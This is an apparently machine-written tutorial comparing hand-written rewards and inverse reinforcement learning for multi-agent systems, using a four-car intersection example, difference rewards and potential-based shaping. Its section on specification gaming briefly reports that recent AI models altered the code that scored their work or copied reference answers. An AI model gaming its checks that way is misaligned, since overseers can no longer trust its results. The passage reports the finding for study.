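# Writing Rewards by Hand or Inferring Them from Demonstrations in Multi-Agent Systems

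## Two ways to give a group of agents their goals

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and shifts over many attempts towards behaviour that brings a higher total. The rule that produces the numbers is the *reward function*. It is the only information in training about what the agent is for, so an agent with the wrong reward function will learn the wrong behaviour and may become very good at it.

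In a multi-agent system, several such programs act in one environment: cars at a junction, robots in a warehouse, or controllers on a single processor chip. Each needs a reward function. A designer can write these functions by hand, deciding what counts and how much. Alternatively, an algorithm can infer them from recordings of people or programs that already do the task, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL).

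### Rewards, policies and returns

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation (or *state*). Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, use the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might give the car +1 for any action near the merging point that reduces its speed relative to the car already in the lane, and −1 for any action that increases it.

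A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. For example, a car's policy might be to brake if another car is closer to the crossing and otherwise hold speed. A policy may also leave some choices to chance, such as braking with probability 0.7.

The running example is a small, made-up driving problem in which four cars approach a four-way intersection. At each step, every car slows down, holds its speed or speeds up. A car receives a reward of 2 for arriving and −4 for colliding. A discount makes later arrivals worth less, so the cars compete for the crossing.

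Discounting multiplies a reward that comes *t* steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The *discounted return* is the sum of all rewards after discounting. If $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a car that arrives at step 5 has a return of $2 \times 0.9^5$, or about 1.18. If it lets the others through and arrives at step 8, its return is about 0.86. A collision at step 4 lowers its return by about 2.62.

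These numbers determine how much risk a well-trained car will take. Suppose it can either rush and arrive at step 5, unless it crashes at step 4, or hang back and arrive safely at step 8. Rushing has the higher expected return if the chance of a crash is below about 8.4%. A designer who chose 2 for arriving and −4 for colliding may not have intended that threshold.

### Several agents in one game

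The standard model of agents in a shared, changing environment is the *Markov game*. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) defines a Markov game as having a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and all the agents' actions, a distribution over starting states, and a separate reward function for each agent. At the intersection, the state is the position and speed of all four cars. If each car has three actions, there are 81 possible combinations of actions at every step, and the next state depends on the combination.

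Each car's reward can also depend on the combination of actions, which is the main difference from the single-agent case. Speeding up is good for one car if the car on its right brakes and bad if it doesn't, so a car's best policy depends on what the others do. Yu and his co-authors therefore replace the optimal policy with an equilibrium. The best-known kind is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own.

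In a two-car version, both cars are at the crossing, and each can go or wait. If only one goes, it arrives at once and earns 2, while the other follows one step later and earns 1.8 after discounting. The first number in each cell is what car A earns.

| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | −4, −4 | 2, 1.8 |
| Car A waits | 1.8, 2 | both face the same choice one step later |

"A goes, B waits" is a Nash equilibrium. If A switched to waiting, it could earn at most 1.8, and if B switched to going, it would crash. "B goes, A waits" is also an equilibrium, for the same reasons. In a third equilibrium, each car goes with a probability of about 14% at every step until somebody moves. Each car then earns about 1.13 on average, less than in either of the first two equilibria, and roughly one encounter in thirteen ends in a collision, yet neither car can do better by changing its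 policy alone. So complete and correct reward functions do not determine how the cars will behave. Two cars that separately learned different equilibria could meet at the crossing and both go.

Training adds another difficulty because the agents all learn at the same time. When one car changes its policy, the problem facing the other cars changes too. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

Assigning credit is another difficulty. The operator often cares about a result of the whole group, such as the time until all four cars have cleared the junction. If every car receives that score, a car that braked at the right moment gets the same reward as one that got in the way. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, work on this problem in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where agents must hand things to one another and share narrow corridors.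 The basic reward is sparse and goes equally to all agents, so designers add smaller rewards for useful steps along the way. Urgun and Gungor warn that agents may then collect the smaller rewards in ways that hinder the task, for instance by hoarding resources or concentrating on one subtask while the corridor jams.

### From recordings to rewards

A *demonstration* is a recording of the states and actions of someone doing the task. Arora and Doshi mention NGSIM, a public data set of the recorded paths of real cars, including cars at freeway entry ramps. Such recordings are much easier to get than a driver's full policy, which would have to cover every situation the driver could meet.

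An agent can learn from demonstrations in two quite different ways. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates both with an expert who supplies example routes through a city. Behaviour cloning learns a policy directly from the routes, such as turning left at a particular corner. IRL infers a reward function that best explains the expert's choices. An agent can then train on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning and find routes from places the expert never visited.

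Written and inferred rewards can have the very same form. A common one, which Arora and Doshi set out, is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + w_2\phi_2(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

Each feature $\phi$ measures something about the state and action, and each weight $w$ sets how much it matters. At the intersection, $\phi_1$ is 1 when the car arrives and $\phi_2$ is 1 when it collides, and each is 0 otherwise. A designer who writes the reward picks the weights 2 and −4. An IRL algorithm receives recordings of cars crossing and searches for the weights that fit them best, though many different weights usually fit equally well. Many newer methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network, which can represent far more complicated rewards but has no short list of weights to read.

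### The argument for writing them

The argument for written rewards combines three claims, which are logically separate: one could be true and the others false.

Written rewards are said to be readable, meaning that a person can inspect one and check it before any agent trains on it. Calculating the 8.4% risk above required only the two weights and the discount. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, complain that traditional IRL yields black-box models that are hard to interpret and debug. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly prefer robot rewards expressed as program code because it stays interpretable, and object that rewards learned from data are hard to correct once they go wrong. With several agents, an unreadable reward can also hide a failure to generalise to new players. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in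 Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that naively learned rewards tend to lack insightful structure, and that they produce undesirable behaviour when the agents meet players different from those in training.

All this supports readable rewards, which aren't quite the same as rewards written by people. Sapora and colleagues' own method is a form of IRL in which a language model searches for reward code that explains the demonstrations and that a person can inspect. Lee and colleagues also have a language model write the code.

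IRL treats behaviour as evidence of goals, so it needs some assumption about how well the demonstrators pursue their goals. *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2018) points out that existing methods for competitive settings implicitly assumed optimal demonstrators. Drivers at the intersection, for example, might misjudge gaps and rush when the real chance of a crash is 20%, believing it to be far lower. Given that arriving is worth 2, an algorithm that treats their choice as optimal would infer a collision penalty of at most about 0.64, when the true penalty is 4. Agents trained on the inferred reward would then drive recklessly on purpose, whereas the drivers did so by mistake. A designer who writes −4 by hand doesn't inherit this error but may make others.

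The last claim concerns *tuning cost*, meaning the data, computation and expert time needed to adjust a reward and retrain the agents until they behave acceptably. To make the cars more careful, a designer who writes the reward by hand changes −4 to −10 and trains again. A designer who uses IRL may first have to find more careful drivers, record them and repeat the inference. Recording a group is particularly difficult because all its members must perform well at the same time. Urgun and Gungor say that collecting synchronized, high-quality multi-agent demonstrations is often prohibitively expensive in simulation work. Lee and colleagues add that learned reward models can be large and need a lot of computation in simulators that run many copies of the task in parallel.

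However, neither paper defends writing rewards by hand. Urgun and Gungor call reward design labour-intensive, and Lee and colleagues describe the manual process as slow, brittle and full of trial and error.

### HiDVFS: written rewards for a processor

In *HiDVFS*, Pivezhandi, Saifullah and Jannesari (2026) object to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and write their rewards by hand. Their system controls the power of a multicore processor through dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS), which runs cores faster or slower to trade speed against energy and heat. It has three agents. A profiler agent picks how many cores to use and at what frequency, a thermal agent picks which cores, and a priority agent decides which tasks come first.

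Pivezhandi and colleagues describe current IRL algorithms as computationally demanding, dependent on human experts and impractical when there are very many states and actions, and say that poor or suboptimal demonstrations can hinder learning. They base these claims mostly on earlier literature and don't test them. The objection to relying on experts seems natural in this field, since few people choose core frequencies by hand for every job.

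In place of demonstrations they write one formula per agent. The profiler agent's reward is

$$R_1 = \beta\,\frac{M_{\text{target}}}{M+\epsilon} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{E_{\text{target}}}{E+\epsilon}$$

where $M$ is the *makespan* (the time until all the work is finished), $E$ is the average energy use, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between speed and energy. The thermal agent's reward starts from 1 at a target of 50°C and falls by 0.05 for each degree below the target but by 0.5 for each degree above it, with a penalty of 1 at the moment the temperature crosses the line from below. At 48°C the agent therefore gets 0.9, and at 52°C it gets 0, or −1 if it has only just crossed. The priority agent's reward is $(M_{\text{target}}-M)/M_{\text{target}}$, so a job that takes 5 seconds against a target of 4 earns −0.25.

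The time and energy targets come from measurements at four extreme settings, which combine the lowest or highest frequency with one core or all cores. Pivezhandi and colleagues chose the reward weights by grid search, trying a set of values and keeping the best, and settled on $\beta = 1$. Values of 0.5 and 0.7 slowed learning without saving energy.

With $\beta = 1$, the energy term disappears from the formula, so the agent that sets the frequency in this energy-aware scheduler gets no direct reward for saving energy. Pivezhandi and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a job that finishes sooner usually uses less energy anyway. But a reader could quickly see from the formula alone that the reward is missing. This readability is an advantage of writing rewards by hand, though the paper does not argue for them on that ground.

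Besides the three formulas, the reward also depends on two learned components. One is a model of the processor, which the system uses to predict future states and compute rewards on those predictions. The other weights the inputs by importance. These components are harder to read than the formulas, and it isn't clear how much they contribute. According to the main text, a simpler, single-agent version got good results because of the predictions, but the supplementary material lists that version's final configuration as model-free, with no planning steps.

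On a test job, HiDVFS averaged 4.16 seconds over its last ten rounds of training, against 11.79 seconds for GearDVFS, an earlier scheduler that the team re-implemented. GearDVFS also has a written reward, but that reward is for keeping processor utilization within a band and does not depend on when a job finishes. When the team gave GearDVFS a reward aimed at finishing time, it improved only to 10.55 seconds, so most of the gap came from the design of the agents rather than from the reward. The experiments show that a group of agents can learn this task from written rewards without demonstrations, but because none of the methods compared uses IRL, it is still unknown whether inferred rewards would have done worse.

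### The case for inferring them

Those who favour inference start from the difficulty of writing a good reward. Yu and colleagues argue that hand-tuning gets harder with each added agent, because agents may have completely different goals, as well as different states and actions. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that each reward function must fit its agent's goals. Four identical cars can share the same two weights, one for delay and one for hard stops. If one is an ambulance and another a bus with standing passengers, the designer has to decide how much delay and hard stops should count for each. Since each car's best policy depends on the others, changing a weight for the ambulance can also upset the bus's behaviour, even if the bus's own reward stays the same.

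Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise hand-written rewards more sharply in *Spatiotemporal Attention-Augmented Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, which studies how to share out jobs among vehicles such as those in an automated warehouse. They call these rewards subjective, laborious to adapt to new scenarios and often misaligned with real operational objectives. They want the vehicles to travel short distances and the tasks to wait as little as possible, but they note that the importance of each varies with the application, so whoever writes the reward has to make a subjective choice about how to weight them numerically. Yin and colleagues would rather infer the weighting from expert behaviour, although their method does so by adjusting an existing hand-written reward.

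A written reward may be misaligned because it captures what was easy to write rather than everything the designer wants. The merging car's +1 and −1 cover matching the speed of the traffic, but as Arora and Doshi observe, they leave out keeping a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind. According to the 2018 paper on competitive IRL, a naive written reward may also miss the balance between safety, speed and simplicity of manoeuvre in driving. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that must push a package to a target. If the reward is mainly for the package getting there, the robot may throw it. At the intersection, an operator who is accountable for the collision rate would hardly accept a reward under which a collision risk of 800 per 10,000 crossings is worth taking to save three steps.

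Experts often manage such balances without being able to state them. In their survey, Arora and Doshi describe a project that used IRL to recover an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights. A remotely controlled helicopter then learned advanced manoeuvres from the resulting reward. It's hard to imagine anyone writing those 24 weights from scratch. But Arora and Doshi also concede that roughly specified rewards are good enough in many domains.

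Proponents of inference also say that a reward function transfers to new surroundings better than a policy does. This favours IRL over copying behaviour directly, but not over hand-written rewards, which transfer in the same way. Having several agents can also cause problems for inference as well as for reward design. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, blame hand-designed rewards for agents that miss the intended goal, but acknowledge that extra agents also widen the gap between the objective an IRL algorithm learns and the true one.

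The two sides disagree about which rewards are hard to adapt because they count different kinds of effort. Yin and colleagues say written rewards are hard to adapt because a designer has to do the work of moving them from one scenario to another. Lee and colleagues say this of learned rewards, which need curated data, computing time and repairs to the learned model when the agent misbehaves.

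## Writing the rewards by hand

A designer who writes rewards by hand starts by listing the outcomes that matter, choosing a measurement to stand for each, and giving each measurement a weight. In a multi-agent system, the designer also decides which agent receives which reward, and may add smaller rewards that guide learning. The agents then train, and the designer watches what they do and usually changes some of the numbers. The designer can make mistakes at any of these steps, but can catch several of them on paper before training begins.

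### From outcomes to measurable terms

At the intersection, the list might include arriving, colliding, nearly colliding, braking hard and holding up the cars behind. A simulator can detect collisions directly, but a near miss needs a definition, such as two cars passing through the same spot within one second of each other. The cars train on that definition, so they receive no penalty for a gap of 1.1 seconds, even if it would frighten a passenger. Anything missing from the list has a weight of zero. If the reward has no term for hard braking, a car may learn to approach fast and brake late because this sometimes gets it across sooner.

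Designers benefit from writing down the real aim separately from the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call this aim the task metric. It may be as simple as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so designers usually train the agents on a reward that also gives points along the way. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help a particular algorithm learn. If the trained agents do well on the training reward but badly on the one that states the problem, the designer knows that the training reward is at fault.

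### Setting the weights

The weights fix how much of one outcome an agent will give up for another, and simple arithmetic shows what a given set of weights implies. Suppose a car at the line can go now, with a probability $p$ of colliding, or wait and arrive safely five steps later. Let the discount factor be 0.95 this time, so that a reward five steps away counts for $0.95^5$, or about 0.774, of its full value. Going now has the higher expected return if

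$$2(1-p) - 4p > 2 \times 0.774$$

The left side is $2 - 6p$ and the right side is about 1.55, so the car goes whenever the risk is below about 7.5%.

The numbers 2 and −4 looked reasonable. A collision costs twice as much as an arrival earns, which sounds cautious. But waiting five steps costs the car only 0.45, while a collision costs it 6 in all: the penalty of 4 and the 2 that it would have earned. The break-even risk is the first cost divided by the second. For an arrival reward $r$, a collision penalty $c$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a wait of $k$ steps, it is

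$$p^* = \frac{r(1-\gamma^k)}{r+c}$$

With an arrival reward of 2 and a wait of five steps, the limit moves as follows.

| Discount factor | Collision −4 | Collision −10 | Collision −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 13.7% | 6.8% | 0.80% |
| 0.95 | 7.5% | 3.8% | 0.44% |
| 0.99 | 1.6% | 0.82% | 0.10% |

The discount factor matters as much as the penalty, although few people would think of it as a safety setting. Booth and colleagues note that it is formally part of the problem, but that people typically choose it to give the learning algorithm a workable horizon. An engineer who lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 because training is slow also raises the acceptable risk of a crash from 1.6% to 7.5%.

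The designer can also use the formula to find the penalty that matches a chosen level of risk. To make the cars refuse any risk above 1 in 10,000, the penalty would have to be about 4,500, which is hard to guess. A penalty that large also makes learning harder. Untrained cars act more or less at random and crash often, while a car that never enters the crossing earns 0, which is better than entering unless the risk is below about 1 in 2,260. The cars may therefore learn to stay put long before they learn to cross safely. The designer could subtract 0.1 for each step spent waiting, but this doubles what a car loses in a five-step wait, and so doubles the risk it will accept.

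So far each car has looked after its own reward. Suppose instead that two cars, A and B, each receive the sum of both rewards. If A waits, both arrive at step 5. If A goes and there is no collision, A arrives now and B still arrives at step 5. If they collide, the sum is −8. Going now is better for A if

$$(1-p)(2 + 1.55) - 8p > 2 \times 1.55$$

which holds for risks up to about 3.9%. Sharing the reward lowers the limit almost as far as raising the penalty to −10 does, because the other car's loss now appears in A's reward as well.

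### Who receives which reward

Sharing rewards can make agents careful, but it also changes the game they are playing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If each player instead receives the sum of the two rewards, each gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 2 if both defect, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. A designer may well prefer this game, but agents that have learned to play it could do badly against players who each pursue their own reward.

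A shared reward also makes it harder for an agent to learn what it did right. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) compares three ways of handing out rewards. A shared (or global) reward goes equally to every agent, whatever it contributed. An individual (or local) reward depends only on what the agent itself achieved, for example how many pieces of waste it brought to the bin. Such an agent has no reason to help the others, or even to let them do their work. A *difference reward* pays each agent for what it added to the team's result. In the notation of *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), agent $i$ receives

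$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

where $G(z)$ is the team's score and $G(z_{-i})$ is the score with agent $i$'s contribution removed.

In one example, three robots have to watch three zones, A, B and C. The team's score is the number of zones that contain at least one robot. At first, robot 1 is in zone A and robots 2 and 3 are both in zone B, so the score is 2. Removing robot 1 would lower the score to 1, but removing either of the others would leave it at 2. One possible individual reward gives each robot 1 for standing in any zone.

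| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared reward | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If robot 3 moves to zone C, all three zones have a robot. Robot 3's individual reward stays at 1, so that reward gives it no incentive to move. Its shared reward rises from 2 to 3 and its difference reward from 0 to 1, so both encourage the move.

The shared reward is less helpful when several robots move at once, as they constantly do during training. Suppose robot 3 moves to zone C while robot 1 moves from A to B. The score is still 2, so a shared reward gives no sign that robot 3's move was good and robot 1's was bad. Under difference rewards, robot 3's reward rises from 0 to 1 and robot 1's falls from 1 to 0. Shared rewards become even less helpful with more agents. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*,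 simulated 168 agents that each picked a night of the week, and expected that any one agent would find it hard to learn from a shared reward because its choice was such a small part of the total.

Difference rewards keep the agents working for the team because they have a property called *factoredness*. According to *COSAC* (2026), an agent's reward is factored if, with the other agents' actions held fixed, any change of action that raises the agent's reward also raises the team's, and vice versa. A difference reward is factored because the subtracted term, $G(z_{-i})$, does not depend on what agent $i$ does. When the agent compares two actions, that term cancels and only the change in the team's score remains. The robots' individual reward is not factored, since robot 3's move to zone C raises the team's score but leaves its own reward unchanged.

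Individual and difference rewards clearly differ when agents get in one another's way. In one problem from *Analysing Congestion Problems*, agents choose between resources, and a resource chosen by $x$ agents yields a local reward of $xe^{-x/c}$, which is highest when $x = c$. If $c = 5$ and ten agents choose the same resource, each gets a local reward of about 1.35. With nine agents, the resource would have yielded about 1.49, so each of the ten has a difference reward of about −0.13. An agent that sees only the local reward cannot tell that the group would be better off if it left.

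Difference rewards require the designer to know what would have happened without the agent. This is easy for three robots and a count of zones. At the intersection, removing one car from the record is not enough, because the others would have driven differently without it. A simulator can rerun the crossing without the car, which takes one extra run per car, but at a real junction somebody would have to estimate the result. The difference rewards also need not add up to the team's score. In the table they add up to 1 when the score is 2, because removing either robot from zone B leaves the score unchanged, although removing both would lower it. Difference rewards are good for teaching agents which way to change, but less suitable for measuring how much each one contributed.

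### Adding guidance without moving the goal

Suppose the cars now have sensible weights and each receives the right reward, but they still learn slowly because an untrained car seldom gets across. The designer might add small bonuses for behaviour that seems to lead in the right direction, which is called *reward shaping*. For example, a car could get 0.15 for every step on which it keeps a safe distance from all the others. A car that stops at the line and never moves again would then collect $0.15/(1-0.95) = 3$ in total. Crossing at once earns 2, and crossing safely at step 5 earns about 2.2 with the bonuses included, so a well-trained car would wait forever.

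Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of guidance that rules out such accidents. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

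$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

At the intersection, the potential could be −0.2 for each car length left before the far side. A car five lengths away has a potential of −1. If it moves one length forward, its potential rises to −0.8 and it receives $0.95 \times (-0.8) + 1 = 0.24$. It receives 0.23, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20 for the next four steps, and the five bonuses add up to exactly 1 after discounting. A car that stays five lengths away forever receives 0.05 at every step, which also adds up to 1 after discounting.

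The equality holds because, in the discounted sum of these bonuses, the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ of each step cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ of the next, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. A car's discounted return changes by this amount whatever the car does, so a policy that was best without the bonuses is still best with them. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any other kind of bonus for moving between states, there are problems in which it leads the agent to a worse policy.

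With several agents there is usually no single best policy, so the guarantee has to concern equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, fix the policies of all agents but one and compare what the remaining agent can earn. Shaping changes its return by the same amount for every policy it might choose, so its best replies to the others stay the same. This holds for every agent, so the game keeps the same Nash equilibria. The result holds even if only some agents receive shaping, and each can have its own potential. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also prove the converse, that a shaping reward without the potential-based form can change the equilibria of some games.

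The guarantee has conditions that are easy to miss. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* stresses that each potential may depend on the state but not on what the other agents do, so the guarantee does not cover a bonus to one car for another car's quick crossing. Lu and colleagues require a potential of 0 in every state that ends the game, which at the intersection includes collisions. The discount factor in the bonus must also match the one the agents learn with. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used 1.0 for the shaping and 0.95 for most of the training, and reported that the mismatch made little practical difference. But that project trained neural networks, and there was no proof that they would learn the best policy in the first place.

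### What shaping still changes

Shaping that preserves a game's equilibria can still change how the agents behave, because a game may have several equilibria and shaping can affect which one they learn. Many algorithms store a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based bonuses has the same effect as using the potentials as the initial Q-values. A single agent that learns for long enough will overcome poor initial values. In a group, each agent's early choices affect what all the others experience, so the initial values may lead the group to a different equilibrium.

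Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent starts by choosing between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one, where both agents must then pick the same action. The reward is 10 if they match and -10 if they don't. The equilibria are to take the safe branch, or to take the risky branch and match. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version of the game 100 times, with 100,000 rounds of training per run.

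Without shaping, the agents reached the best result about 72% of the time. Potentials that favoured matching raised this to 100%. With potentials that favoured a mismatch, the agents played safe and never settled on the best result. They didn't learn to mismatch either, because mismatching is not an equilibrium and potential-based shaping cannot make it one. Agents did learn to mismatch in another version, which gave them ordinary bonuses of 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch. These bonuses made mismatching an equilibrium, because it was worth 30 after the loss of 10, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for playing safe.

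Badly chosen potentials therefore carry a limited risk for a designer. In this game the agents lost one point with them, compared with 20 with the careless bonus. Good potentials might also help determine which of several acceptable equilibria a group learns. For example, two cars at a crossing need a convention about who goes first, and potentials that favour states in which the car from the right is ahead could steer them towards one. The experiment used only six states, though, so it would be unwise to expect 100% from a larger system. *SAT-MARL* warns that shaping can improve or worsen performance, depending on the scenario and the designer's hunches.

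*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines shaping with difference rewards, and points out that shaping requires knowledge of the domain, because somebody has to know which states are promising. *ARMS* (2026) automates this for multi-agent tasks with sparse rewards. It reports better results than either no shaping or potential-based shaping, and attributes some of the gain to wider exploration, which kept agents from settling too early on poor behaviour.

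Many designers do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on direct bonuses, which may change the best policy, and that studies reporting faster learning from potential-based shaping mostly used grids or other simple systems. Direct bonuses are also easier to interpret. Devidze (2024), *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, says that a good training reward should leave the best policies unchanged, be interpretable and speed up learning. The potential-based bonus at the intersection meets the first criterion, but someone reading the log may not see why a car earns 0.05 for standing still. And if the original weights make a 7.5% collision risk acceptable, potential-based shaping will preserve that too.

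### How designers go wrong

Most designers don't work through these calculations. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Their paper also cites a review of self-driving research that found trial-and-error reward design in every publication it surveyed.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward. The group consisted of 17 doctoral students, 5 research master's students, 7 advanced undergraduates and a postdoctoral researcher. The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants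 chose a learning algorithm and its settings and wrote four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The task metric would have worked as a reward, giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

Even so, 97% of the participants added guidance of their own, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy did not solve the task in every layout of the grid. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tests a reward only on an easy layout could miss that it fails on others.

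One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These rewards seem sensible as a ranking of how good each situation is, but they make drinking forever the best policy. An agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 on most steps, whereas getting to the food takes a long walk, and the agent would probably be hungry and thirsty for part of it, at −1 per step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked situations in this way, and that only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. Anyone who picks 2 for an arrival and −4 for a collision at the intersection, because a collision seems twice as bad as an arrival is good, is also ranking situations.

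Trial and error also tied the rewards to particular algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm. One participant's discarded reward led to about 138,000 hunger-free steps over all of training with an algorithm called DDQN, while the submitted reward led to about 1,000. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned the task from them. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

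The study was a harsh test because participants had only an hour with an unfamiliar problem. Most were students, and practitioners usually have longer to find their mistakes. But the problem had only one agent and four numbers. A multi-agent reward is probably harder to get right, though nobody seems to have run the same study with a multi-agent task.

### When agents exploit the reward

An agent that drinks forever has found the best policy for a reward that doesn't describe the task. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (DeepMind, 2020) attributes the problem to the task description rather than the learning algorithm. Better algorithms therefore won't fix it, and they may make it worse by finding loopholes that weaker ones miss.

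METR, which tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the newest ones sometimes changed the code that scored their work or copied a reference answer instead of solving the problem. These models were doing software development and AI research, not training as a team on a hand-written reward, so the findings are only indirect evidence about multi-agent systems.

Agents can also exploit rewards together in ways that none could alone. To encourage courtesy, the designer of the intersection might give a car 0.25 whenever it stops to let another go first. Two cars could then take turns, one stopping while the other creeps forward, and never cross. Each would earn 0.25 on every second step, worth about 2.6 to the car that stops first and 2.4 to the other, while crossing immediately is worth only 2. A test with one car would never reveal this, because a lone car has nobody to stop for. Similarly, the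 hoarding that Urgun and Gungor describe in the simulated kitchen does harm only when another agent needs what the first is holding.

Once someone has seen the two cars yielding to each other, the reward is simple to fix. The designer can read the courtesy term, see why it rewards this behavior, and remove it or replace it with a potential-based term. But someone has to notice the behavior first, because the problem was not obvious from the formula.

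Writing the reward by hand avoids the demonstrators' mistakes, but the designer may forget an outcome, misjudge how much a wait should count, or reward something that only resembles the goal. These mistakes also follow patterns. Most of Booth and colleagues' participants made the same kind of mistake, scoring how good each moment was and overlooking how the scores would add up. Booth and colleagues therefore suggest treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted and correcting for the errors people typically make, much as an IRL algorithm might correct for drivers' errors.

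## Inferring the rewards from demonstrations

An engineer who infers rewards starts with recordings of the task, such as drivers crossing the intersection, and picks a model of how the drivers choose and how they respond to one another. An algorithm searches for the reward functions that make the recorded behaviour most likely under that model, and new agents train on those rewards. The engineer then compares the new agents with the demonstrators, either action by action or, if a true reward exists, by how much of that reward each group earns.

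The recordings have to cover all the agents at the same time. Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023), in *Dec-AIRL*, filmed two people working together to sort onions and pick out the blemished ones. Footage of only one sorter would not have shown why that person left an onion for the other. A camera opposite each person recorded that person's actions, and a neural network converted each pair of synchronised video frames into states and actions.

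### From choices to values

Most of the methods in this section use the same model of choice, in which drivers sometimes make mistakes but are less likely to make those that lose more reward. If the model assumed that drivers always took the best action, a single rash move in the recordings would have a probability of zero under the true reward, and the algorithm would have to reject that reward.

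Let $Q(a)$ be the return a driver can expect after taking action $a$, and $\pi(a)$ the probability of taking it. The model supposes that the driver's policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) + \frac{1}{\beta}H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

The first term is the average return. The second contains the *entropy* $H$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, so it favours some randomness. The precision parameter $\beta$ sets how little the randomness counts. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, which means that $Q(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a)$ has the same value for every action. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it follows that

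$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

This is *noisily rational* (or Boltzmann) choice. With $\beta$ near 0 the driver picks at random, and with a very large $\beta$ the driver almost always picks the best action. For any two actions, the denominators cancel, and the ratio of their frequencies gives the difference in their values:

$$Q(a) - Q(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}$$

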